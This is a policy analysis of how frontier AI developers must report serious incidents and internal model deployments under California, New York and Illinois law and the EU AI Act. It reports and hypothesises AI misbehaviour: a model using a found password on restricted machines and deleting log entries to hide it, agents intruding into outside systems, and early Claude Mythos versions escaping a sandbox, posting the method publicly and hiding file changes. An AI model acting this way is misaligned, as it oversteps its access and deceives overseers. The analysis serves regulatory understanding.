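If someone used the stolen model to injure a person on 10 June, the theft would become reportable once the developer learned of the connection. The laws don't specify how direct the connection must be, or whether the incident date would be 1 March or 10 June. The developer could avoid the problem of choosing a date by giving both.

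Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI intrusion, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

In a hypothetical attack on 3 May 2027, a group releases a chemical weapon in a railway station, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 30. The group made the weapon with expert-level help from a publicly available frontier model. The attackers did not steal the model's weights, and the model did what its users asked, so the attack is reportable only if a catastrophic risk has materialised.

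There were 42 casualties, but a catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to *more than 50* people. The developer could argue that this risk materialises only when more than 50 people are hurt. A regulator could reply that the risk did materialise, because an attack in a busy station might easily have hurt hundreds, and that the laws require only "harm" as a result. The developer's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a risk materialising, but under that reading a company would not have to report a chemical attack that killed 12 people. Because the reports are confidential, a cautious company would file one.

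With 60 casualties, the attack would qualify on either reading, unless the attackers could have found much the same information elsewhere. But a cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients might not qualify, because cyberattacks count as catastrophic risks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". The laws don't specify whose oversight counts, so a criminal who checked and approved each of the model's steps would arguably be providing it.

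Suppose that on 14 April 2027 an engineer asks a model to speed up a slow program. The model finds a password in a file, uses it to run the program on restricted machines, and deletes the record of this from the activity log. It has deceived its developer and subverted the developer's monitoring during ordinary work, when nobody was testing it for deception.

Whether the developer must report this depends on whether the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. If the restricted machines only had faster chips, the developer could reasonably conclude that the episode was worrying but showed no such increase. If they held the model's own weights, the model would have shown that it could reach them and hide having done so, which would make an escape more plausible. Evading the developer's control is one of the listed ways in which a model can cause a catastrophe, but the developer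 would still need to judge whether an escape could lead to harm on the required scale. Two careful companies could disagree about whether to report the episode, even if they had the same logs.

### Counting the days

California's 15 days and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can end almost two weeks apart, even if they start together.

Suppose the station attack caused 60 casualties, and the police show the developer at 9 a.m. on Monday 10 May that its model helped the attackers. The reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 13 May, and the report to California is due by Tuesday 25 May. None of the incident provisions excludes weekends, so if the police had come at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 72 hours would have ended at 6 p.m. on Monday.

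If the police believe the group has more of the chemical, the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer then has until 9 a.m. on 11 May to disclose it to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. There is no exception for attacks the authority already knows about, but the developer could probably comply by telling the police what it knows about how the group used the model.

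The developer should still file the ordinary reports after an urgent warning. In California and New York, the warning probably does not replace the later report, even though the ordinary deadline is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The warning and the report can go to different authorities, and the police have no duty under these laws to forward a warning to the state's AI regulators.

### When reporting starts in Illinois

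Law firms' summaries of the Illinois law give different impressions of when incident reporting begins. Davis Wright Tremaine includes it in a list of duties that opens "beginning January 1, 2028", but elsewhere gives that date only for the safety framework and audits. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates many of the substantive obligations from 2028. Wilson Sonsini dates most of the law from 1 January 2027.

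Under the enacted text, developers must report incidents from 1 January 2027. Section 99 brings the whole Act into force on that date, and Section 15, which covers incident reports, has no later starting date. The 2028 dates appear only in Section 10 and apply to the framework and the audit.

Large developers must report incidents to Illinois a year before Illinois requires them to publish how they identify and respond to incidents. This gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires them to publish this and New York will from January.

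The Illinois law doesn't address incidents that happened before it took effect. If a model deceived its developer on 20 December 2026 and the developer learned the key facts on 5 January 2027, the developer should probably report by 8 January, since the 72 hours run from learning the facts. The developer could object that new laws normally apply only to later events. It would have a stronger case if it had learned the facts on 30 December, before it had any duty to report to Illinois.

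### What to put in the report

The form in each state must ask for four things. For the cover-up case, a developer could answer them as follows:

- Date of the incident: 14 April 2027.
- Why it qualifies: the model deleted log entries to hide its use of restricted machines, outside any test for deception, and the machines held its own weights.
- Short and plain statement: while speeding up a program for an engineer, the model used a password it had found to reach the machines, then removed the evidence. The developer has found no sign that it copied the weights.
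- Whether the incident was associated with internal use: yes.

The statutes don't require the form to ask for the name of the model, whether the danger is continuing, or what the developer has done about it. A developer could leave out all of this and still cover the four items, but an official would need it to decide whether to warn anyone.

Illinois's law requires the state's form to include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, but its list of what developers must disclose contains only the other three items. A developer could therefore argue that it had met its duty even if it left that answer blank. The omission looks like a drafting error, and a developer would gain little from relying on it.

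The laws set no deadline for amending a report and no limit on the number of amendments, so a company can keep adding details as its investigation continues.

### Where to send it

In California, developers and members of the public can reach the secure reporting portal through a link or a QR code on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

In New York, reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026. Governor Hochul's announcement that day described it as a way for large developers "to register with New York State by January 1, 2027" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The portal requires a login. Members of the public will be able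 to report incidents once the law is in effect.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, but Bot Mutiny points out that neither the law nor the announcement names any company. Chip Dispatch also described the Act as covering companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That limit applies to registration, but frontier developers of any size must report incidents. A smaller developer might therefore have had no contact with DIGIT before its first incident. Because it would have only 72 hours to report, it should find out beforehand how to file.

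On 17 November, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Developers will still send their incident reports to DIGIT.

In Illinois, the emergency management agency must set up a reporting mechanism in consultation with the Attorney General, but the law doesn't make clear whether one submission will count as reporting to both. Unless the state confirms that it will, a developer should send the report to both. The agency's duty to create the mechanism and developers' duty to report both begin on 1 January 2027, so a company with an incident early that month may have to contact the two offices directly.

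### Who can read the reports

The agencies must review every incident report from a developer and *may* review reports from the public. The reporting provisions set no deadline for the review and don't require the agencies to reply. The laws limit whom the agencies can share reports with and require them to publish some information about incidents.

| State | Who else may receive reports | Public summaries |
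|---|---|---|
| California | Legislature, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Annually, beginning 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Other governmental entities, at DIGIT's discretion | Annually, beginning 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | General Assembly, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | By 1 January 2029, then every year |

Before sharing a report, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. In New York, DIGIT *may* consider these risks. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) also suggests reasons to share, including the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies. DIGIT must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, who has no right to receive them under this provision.

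New York's phrase "other governmental entities" is broad enough to include other states, and perhaps foreign regulators. In the station example, DIGIT could alert California up to 12 days before the developer had to report the incident there. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which New York could do without a new law. A shared channel would be most useful in urgent cases, but it would also create another place from which thieves could steal descriptions of companies' security failures.

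The public can't use state records laws to obtain the reports. New York extends its exemption to reports that DIGIT has sent to other agencies. But a state's exemption doesn't control what a federal agency releases, so only federal rules could protect a report that a state had forwarded to one.

The public will get anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the agencies have reviewed. In California, for example, people won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) noted before SB 53 took effect. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers. If California received only one report in a year, even a vague description might identify the company, and Cal OES would have to choose between revealing too much and publishing almost nothing.

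The summaries may also be slow to appear. Illinois might not publish anything about a January 2027 incident until almost two years later. California's annual reporting begins on 1 January 2027, but the law sets no exact due date, so the first summary could arrive well into the year. New York and Illinois must also recommend any changes they think their laws need, and those recommendations would be a natural place to raise gaps such as the theft of weights without injury.

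### SB 53's rules in 2026 and the number of reports

California does not appear to have amended SB 53's incident rules in 2026. CounselStack's copy of the provision, saved in May, contains the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, and later developments do not seem to have changed them. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

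The recommendations that Newsom ordered from state agencies in September may lead to changes. On 18 November, his office announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A shorter statutory deadline or a wider definition of an incident would need the legislature's approval.

Cal OES has been required to accept incident reports since January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published how many it has received. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because a company could have its weights stolen, or its model used in an attack that killed a dozen people, without clearly having to file a report.

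## Reporting a serious incident in the European Union

If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has five days to report the theft to the AI Office. California, New York and Illinois don't require a report in that case. The European duty covers many events that the state laws leave out, but the AI Act itself sets no deadline in days, and lawyers still disagree about which incidents it covers.

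### The duty and the definition

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. This duty applies to each incident and is separate from the two-week notice about compute.

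Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable. If the chemical attack that killed 12 people took place in a European railway station, the developer could not argue, as it could in the states, that there were too few casualties to require a report.

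The European Commission does not appear to have explained these terms for general-purpose models. The closest substitute is its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which interprets the same definition for high-risk AI systems and expressly does not cover Article 55. In the draft, serious harm to health includes any condition that puts someone in hospital. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and large in scale.

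The draft is strictest about infrastructure, where a disruption must be irreversible to qualify. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, the operator has to rebuild physical equipment or loses essential records that nobody can reliably restore. A cyberattack that blacked out a city for two days might therefore not qualify if engineers could switch the grid back on, but it would still be a serious incident if a patient died because of the blackout.

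### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Code's safety and security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, bases the deadline for an initial report on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
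| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

All four periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Weekends probably count, because the Code uses "days" here but "business days" elsewhere. The deadlines don't apply in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define. Signatories also promise to report without undue delay, so the deadlines are outer limits.

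A company has 10 days to report a death but only 5 to report a cyberattack. The Code's 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines match the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. The Act has no special cybersecurity deadline for those systems, so the five-day limit was evidently added in the Code. A short limit makes sense for a breach because an attack may still be spreading. If a cyberattack on a hospital killed a patient, the company would have to meet the five-day deadline first.

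The initial report must contain more than the states' forms require. The company gives the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence linking it to the incident, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. It also notes anything it doesn't yet know.

Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. In the states, such updates are optional. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. It adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed.

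An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company itself decides when it has done this, at least at first. The four-weekly updates end once it declares the incident resolved, so declaring this too early could leave the AI Office without news for 60 days.

Signatories must also look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by telling users and other companies how to report problems. They must keep the resulting records for at least five years. The Code's drafters explained that records should be kept continuously because, by the time a company learns of an incident, it may have lost or overwritten the information that would explain it.

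The Code also covers near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act never mentions them. Companies have to consider near misses when they identify risks and decide whether to update their safety frameworks and model reports. They don't have to report a near miss on its own, but if it seems connected to a later serious incident, they should include it in the report on that incident.

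### Causation and suspicion

The definition includes indirect harm, so a model doesn't have to be the immediate cause. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. The draft's general test is whether the harm would have occurred, or probably would have, without the incident.

Suppose criminals use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's network, then shut the network down themselves. The model is an indirect cause if they would probably not have found the flaw without it. The draft limits causation to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This limit would rarely help the provider of a frontier model, because hacking is one of its most foreseeable misuses.

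Each of the Code's deadlines applies even if signatories only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the harm. Article 55 doesn't address suspicion, and the European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to a model whose development or use "causes a serious incident". A company that hasn't signed the Code could cite the recital as a reason to wait for firm evidence, though a long wait could easily become undue delay.

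The rule is less clear when a company only suspects that its model was involved. If the police show the company that the hospital's attackers used its model, it knows the model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion about causation is enough to require a report. If it has only noticed that the attack resembles its model's usual methods, it could argue that it isn't yet "aware" of any involvement and that the reporting period hasn't begun. The AI Office could reply that the wording about suspicion would have little effect if companies could wait until they were certain their model was involved. A cautious company would count from when it reasonably suspected involvement and mark the uncertain parts of its report.

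### An example: stolen weights

Suppose an intruder copies a systemic-risk model's weights on 1 March 2027. The developer's monitoring system flags unusual outgoing traffic on 8 March, and staff confirm on 10 March that the weights have left the developer's servers. The developer files every report on the last permitted day.

| Date | Event or filing |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2027 | Company becomes aware of the theft |
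| 15 March | Initial report (5 days) |
| 12 April | First intermediate report (4 weeks later) |
| 10 May | Second intermediate report (4 weeks later) |
| 28 May | Company has secured its servers and reassessed the risks, which resolves the incident |
| 27 July | Final report (60 days after resolution) |
| 27 July 2032 | Earliest date the company can discard records made on the day of the final report |

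If the traffic on 8 March had given the company good reason to suspect a theft, the safer deadline for the initial report would be 13 March. The company can resolve the incident without recovering the weights, because the Code requires it to repair the harm only "if possible". Nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted. The AI Office might not receive a complete root-cause analysis until 139 days after the company discovered the theft, although each intermediate report should include whatever the company has found up to that point.

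A company might dispute that it had to report the theft. The Code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, but Article 3(49) does not list such breaches among its harms. The Code also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. On this argument, the five-day deadline would apply only to breaches that also caused one of those harms. The AI Office could answer that the weights are valuable property, but the theft fits the draft guidance's test for property damage poorly, because the owner can still use the original weights after someone has copied them.

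The Code itself gives the AI Office a stronger argument that a signatory must report a theft of model weights even if it harmed nobody. Signatories accepted a text that names the theft of weights, and they agreed to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A company that hadn't signed would have made no such promise, so it would have a better case for not reporting the theft.

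### Companies that have not signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

Companies that have not signed the Code have the same duty under Article 55, but must work out for themselves what "undue delay" means. A sensible company would consider how severe the harm was, whether it was continuing, and what the authorities could do about it. Article 55(2) (as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is published. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests for information showed that it expected providers either to have signed the Code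 or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

The AI Office would therefore probably use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark even for companies that haven't signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might shape expectations for frontier developers globally. A non-signatory that took three weeks to report a death would have to explain why it needed more than twice as long as the Code allows. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of having met the Act's requirements, according to the Code itself, so a signatory that had all the facts about a death on the first day and waited until the tenth to report it might still have delayed unduly.

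### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 sets separate deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. These providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, not to the AI Office. The limit is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several countries. If a hospital's triage system used a general-purpose model and its error killed a patient, the system's provider could have to report under Article 73 and the model's provider under Article 55, which already applies. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*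 (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for one related duty, a fundamental-rights assessment that some users of these systems must carry out. Article 73 relies on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so its deadlines probably have no practical effect yet.

### The Commission's template and the filings of 2026

The Commission published a template for Article 55 reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code's list of required information (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Its stated aim was to make reports consistent and transparent (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). The template doesn't help a company decide whether an incident is serious enough to report.

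Signatories of the Code recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal compares this to data-breach notices under the GDPR, which don't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will always hold in practice. Without such an assurance, a company with a borderline incident would have a reason not to report it.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required that report but may not require one for future incidents.

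Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI also reported its agents' takeover of a German website. On 7 September, a Commission spokesman mentioned a report from OpenAI, which Hennis took to be about the takeover. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the takeover. The spokesman may have meant OpenAI's earlier report on Hugging Face, since The Brussels Times quoted him as saying only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI.

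If OpenAI did file, it may have done more than the Act required. Hennis found no deaths, infrastructure disruption, apparent breach of fundamental-rights duties or serious property damage in the published accounts.

The third known incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. It filed no formal report, which led Euractiv to suggest that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, it probably did not have to report anything.

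Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research activities, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal evaluation. On the other side, Recital 115 mentions a model's "development" as well as its use, and the Code covers the period before release. But neither a recital nor a voluntary code can override an exemption in the Act. If the exemption covers internal testing, a company might have no duty to report what an unreleased model does there, even if the model breaks into someone else's computers.

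Without waiting for formal reports, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk. In early December it was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would let the Commission act even if neither company had missed a reporting deadline.

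## Telling regulators about models still in internal use

A company can use a dangerous model internally for months without any incident that it has to report. In the three states, officials learn about such a model mainly from the internal-use summary, a confidential document that large frontier developers submit on a schedule. The EU has no equivalent, and it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses.

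### What developers send, and how often

If a large frontier developer makes "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models in-house, it must send each state a summary of it. The duty covers internal use of both released and unreleased models. Summaries go to Cal OES in California, DIGIT in New York and the emergency management agency in Illinois.

All three states require reports every three months by default. None of the laws fixes calendar dates, so a company that files first on 1 February would file next on 1 May. California's provision, which Cal OES reproduces on its portal page, also allows "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". The company has to communicate the schedule in writing, but it doesn't need approval. If it chose to report once a year, the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable. In New York, a developer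 can request a different schedule, but it needs DIGIT's agreement.

Illinois's rule is less clear. The developer may specify another reasonable schedule but must notify both the Attorney General and the agency of it in writing, with updates "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". The agency's agreement could apply to the schedule or only to the updates. Morrison Foerster takes it to apply to the schedule, which makes more sense, since an agency would have little reason to approve updates to a schedule it could not refuse. The developer sends the summary itself only to the agency.

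The laws don't specify what a summary must contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies cover their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
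- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A company could probably comply with the state laws without answering any of these. A one-page letter reporting that it had assessed the risk and found it low would still be a summary. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that officials receive no underlying test data and cannot independently check what a company tells them. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should apply to summaries too, which offers some protection. Charnock and colleagues think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since their published frameworks leave a record that others can hold against them. But the summaries are confidential, so outside experts cannot compare them with that record.

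The states also differ in what officials can do with a summary. New York lets DIGIT pass it to other governmental entities. Illinois allows officials to forward incident reports but does not mention summaries. It also limits access to staff with "a specific need to know". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds such restrictions confusing, because assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and states often lack the expertise to act on it.

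New York's confidentiality rule appears to cite the wrong section. The New York State Senate's text exempts reports of internal-use assessments under Section 1421 from the public-records law, but the duty to send summaries of those assessments is in Section 1422. California's law puts the summary duty and the framework duty in the same section, so New York's drafters may have copied the cross-reference without adjusting it. A journalist could argue that the summaries are open to the public, though a court would probably treat the reference as a mistake.

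### Whether the duty rewards assessing less

A company has to send a summary only if it has made an assessment, so the duty is narrower than the word "any" suggests. The summary provisions don't specify which models a developer must assess, how thoroughly, or when. They also don't require a company that has made no assessment to tell the state so. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule, by contrast, would have required statements even from companies with nothing new to report.

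A company also has some control over what counts as an assessment. If its engineers find that a model can break into well-defended computer systems, the company could say that they have measured a capability but that it has not assessed the *catastrophic risk from internal use* until someone considers what the model could do with its access to the company's own network. The company could also leave an assessment open for months and argue that it has nothing to summarise until the assessment is finished.

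Arnold and Llerena argue that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for them encourages companies to do less rigorous assessments or skip them. For example, a company that tests its internal models every week and finds two serious problems has to describe both to officials in three states. A competitor that does one brief assessment a quarter may have nothing troubling to report and therefore look safer.

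Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe in detail how the company handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" in-house. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes the same duty to "write, implement, and comply with" a framework. ARI considered SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard but accepted that it holds developers to their own commitments. A company that promised monthly assessments and made none would be breaking the law, even if it had nothing to summarise. It could weaken the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

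The reply is convincing against a company that wants to make no assessments at all, but less so against one that assesses late or superficially, because the company decides what to promise. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so a company could let 200 engineers use a model and call this a limited trial. They also imagine a company that assesses a system in January and fine-tunes it every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the framework treats each small change as immaterial, the company doesn't have to assess it again.

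A company can also keep its more demanding promises in a separate document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and refers to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for regulatory purposes. A state would probably struggle to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy as part of the legally required framework.

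In Illinois, the duty to send summaries starts in January 2027, a year before the duty to have a framework. During that year, Illinois law will not require any assessments, but the same companies will have to follow their California and New York frameworks.

Companies have their own reasons to test models before giving them to staff. A model that deletes files or leaks passwords harms its developer first, and Anthropic tested Mythos partly to protect its own systems. Companies have less reason to investigate dangers that would fall mainly on other people, such as an attack on a hospital. A simple improvement would be to require at least one assessment of every frontier model in internal use before each filing date. Companies would then gain less by avoiding assessments, though they could still make them superficial.

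### How long companies use models before releasing them

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* reported that governance of companies' internal use of highly advanced AI appeared to be "absent". There is still little systematic evidence on how long this use lasts. The transparency report a company publishes when it releases a model must include the release date, but need not include the date staff began using the model.

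GPT-4 has the longest period of internal availability before release with a published figure. OpenAI had the model available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), which cites the company's system card. Documents for newer models are often vague. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying it used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release and gave staff several versions of Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, but neither quotation includes a date. OpenAI released Astra in 2026, at least 27 days after announcing that the model might have a Critical capability. Staff were already using it at the time of the announcement.

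Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. Anthropic made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026. It published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April, and offered the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work instead of releasing it generally. Some outside pilot users had tried early versions before 7 April, so the period when only Anthropic's staff had access was probably shorter than 42 days.

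Before 24 February, Anthropic held the model back from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff tested whether it might act against the company. Anthropic had not done this with earlier models, which it allowed into internal use as soon as it judged a version ready from tests during training. The staff ran about a dozen kinds of test, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of "coherent misaligned goals" and recommended allowing internal use.

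The worst behaviour appeared only after staff had begun using the model. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for passwords they were not supposed to have, or hid changes they had made to files. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. It ultimately considered the risk manageable and thought the final version behaved much better.

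Anthropic explained that rare misbehaviour in long tasks is hard to reproduce in a short test with few users. This is a problem for any law that relies on a single assessment. An accurate summary of the 24-hour review would have reassured officials about a model that was about to cause dozens of incidents.

The concern applies to several companies. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The finding doesn't show that any agent had done this. But the companies were already using these models, and officials had no other independent account of them.

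### How long a finding can wait

Suppose a large frontier developer's summaries are due on 1 January, 1 April and 1 July 2027, and an unreleased model gains the ability to break into well-defended computer systems on 5 January. The time before a state hears of it has two parts:

delay = (time until the company assesses the risk) + (time until the next filing date)

The default schedule limits the second part to about three months. None of the three laws limits the first part in days.

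| Company finishes its assessment | Summary due | Days since 5 January |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 1 April | 86 |
| 31 March | 1 April | 86 |
| 5 April | 1 July | 177 |
| 5 July | 1 October | 269 |
| Never | No summary due | No limit |

If a company finishes its assessment on 5 April instead of 31 March, it takes five more days, but the state hears about the assessment 91 days later. The company's framework would prevent this only if it set a date for the assessment.

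A longer reporting schedule lengthens the wait. If the company told California that it would report on 1 January and 1 July each year, an assessment finished on 10 February would not reach Cal OES until 1 July. If DIGIT had refused to agree to the same schedule, New York would have the summary on 1 April and could pass it on to California three months before the company had to send it there.

Many models may reach the public before any summary about them is due. If a company keeps a model in-house for 42 days, as with Mythos, and files summaries every 91 days, there is about a 46% chance (42 ÷ 91) that a filing date falls within that period. In the other 54% of cases, the public transparency report comes first. A six-month period like GPT-4's would include about two filing dates.

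Anthropic's filing schedule is not public. If it was filing at the start of each quarter, a summary of the 24-hour review of Mythos would have been due relatively early, on 1 April 2026. That was 36 days after internal use began and six days before the system card came out. The summary would have had to cover the later incidents only if Anthropic had included them in an assessment by then. Anthropic might also have had to file an incident report about the model hiding changes from the company, but only if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

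### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

The AI Act distinguishes between a *model* and a *system*, which is roughly a model together with the software that makes it usable. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use and general-purpose models that a company places on the market. The duties to notify the Commission and report serious incidents apply to models. Pistillo analyses arguments on both sides and concludes that whether the Act applies to internal use "remains an open question".

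Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most models that companies use in their daily work. They rely on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies usually have to connect a model to tools and code before staff can do much with it, so models in internal use would often meet this condition.

The same recital has an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It then adds that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. This seems to remove the exception for those models, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

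The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The law firm Freshfields lists such internal use alongside more obvious ways of placing a model on the market, such as offering it through a phone app.

Under this test, a model that runs a company's public chatbot or chooses between job applicants in Paris would probably count. The hardest case, and perhaps the most important, is a model that only helps engineers in California design its successor. The company could argue that the work is research, which the Act partly exempts, and that nothing has reached the EU market. Kwon and Casper reply that the research exemption is meant for systems built solely for scientific research, and that speeding up commercial development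 shouldn't qualify. Another exemption covers testing before a product reaches the market or enters service, which they interpret as ending once staff start relying on the model for real work. Both replies are reasonable, but there may be no clear point at which an experiment becomes real work.

The duty to notify the Commission within two weeks can apply before training, but the *General FAQ* describes it as a duty to notify the AI Office of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that plans to release its model in Europe should therefore have sent the notice long before staff start using the model, but one that intends to keep its model in-house permanently may argue that it never has to send one.

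The AI Office learns little about internal use from the company's notice. In the example, by 5 January it would know the model's estimated training compute and how the company had calculated it, but not that the model could break into computer systems or that employees were using it. Signatories of the Code of Practice must describe how they have used a model, including to develop and oversee other models, but they do this in the model report, which is due by release. Kwon and Casper conclude that if a model stays in-house, European regulators may see the company's general policy and any serious incidents, but nothing about what the model can do.

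If some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the model report should be due before that use begins, and the AI Office would receive the test results before staff relied on the model. This duty would be much stronger than any in the three states. It follows from the Commission's own interpretation, but a company could object that the Code's drafters had ordinary releases in mind. The AI Office can also ask a provider for more information, though it needs some reason to suspect that a relevant model exists.

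### Notice before use, at intervals or continuously

A law could require companies to notify officials before staff start using a model, when the company finds a danger, or at fixed intervals, or it could give officials continuous access to company records. In the example, the company opens the model to all its engineers on 12 January and finishes its assessment on 10 February. The table uses a hypothetical 15-day deadline, taken from California's deadline for reporting incidents.

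| Kind of notice | When officials would hear | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
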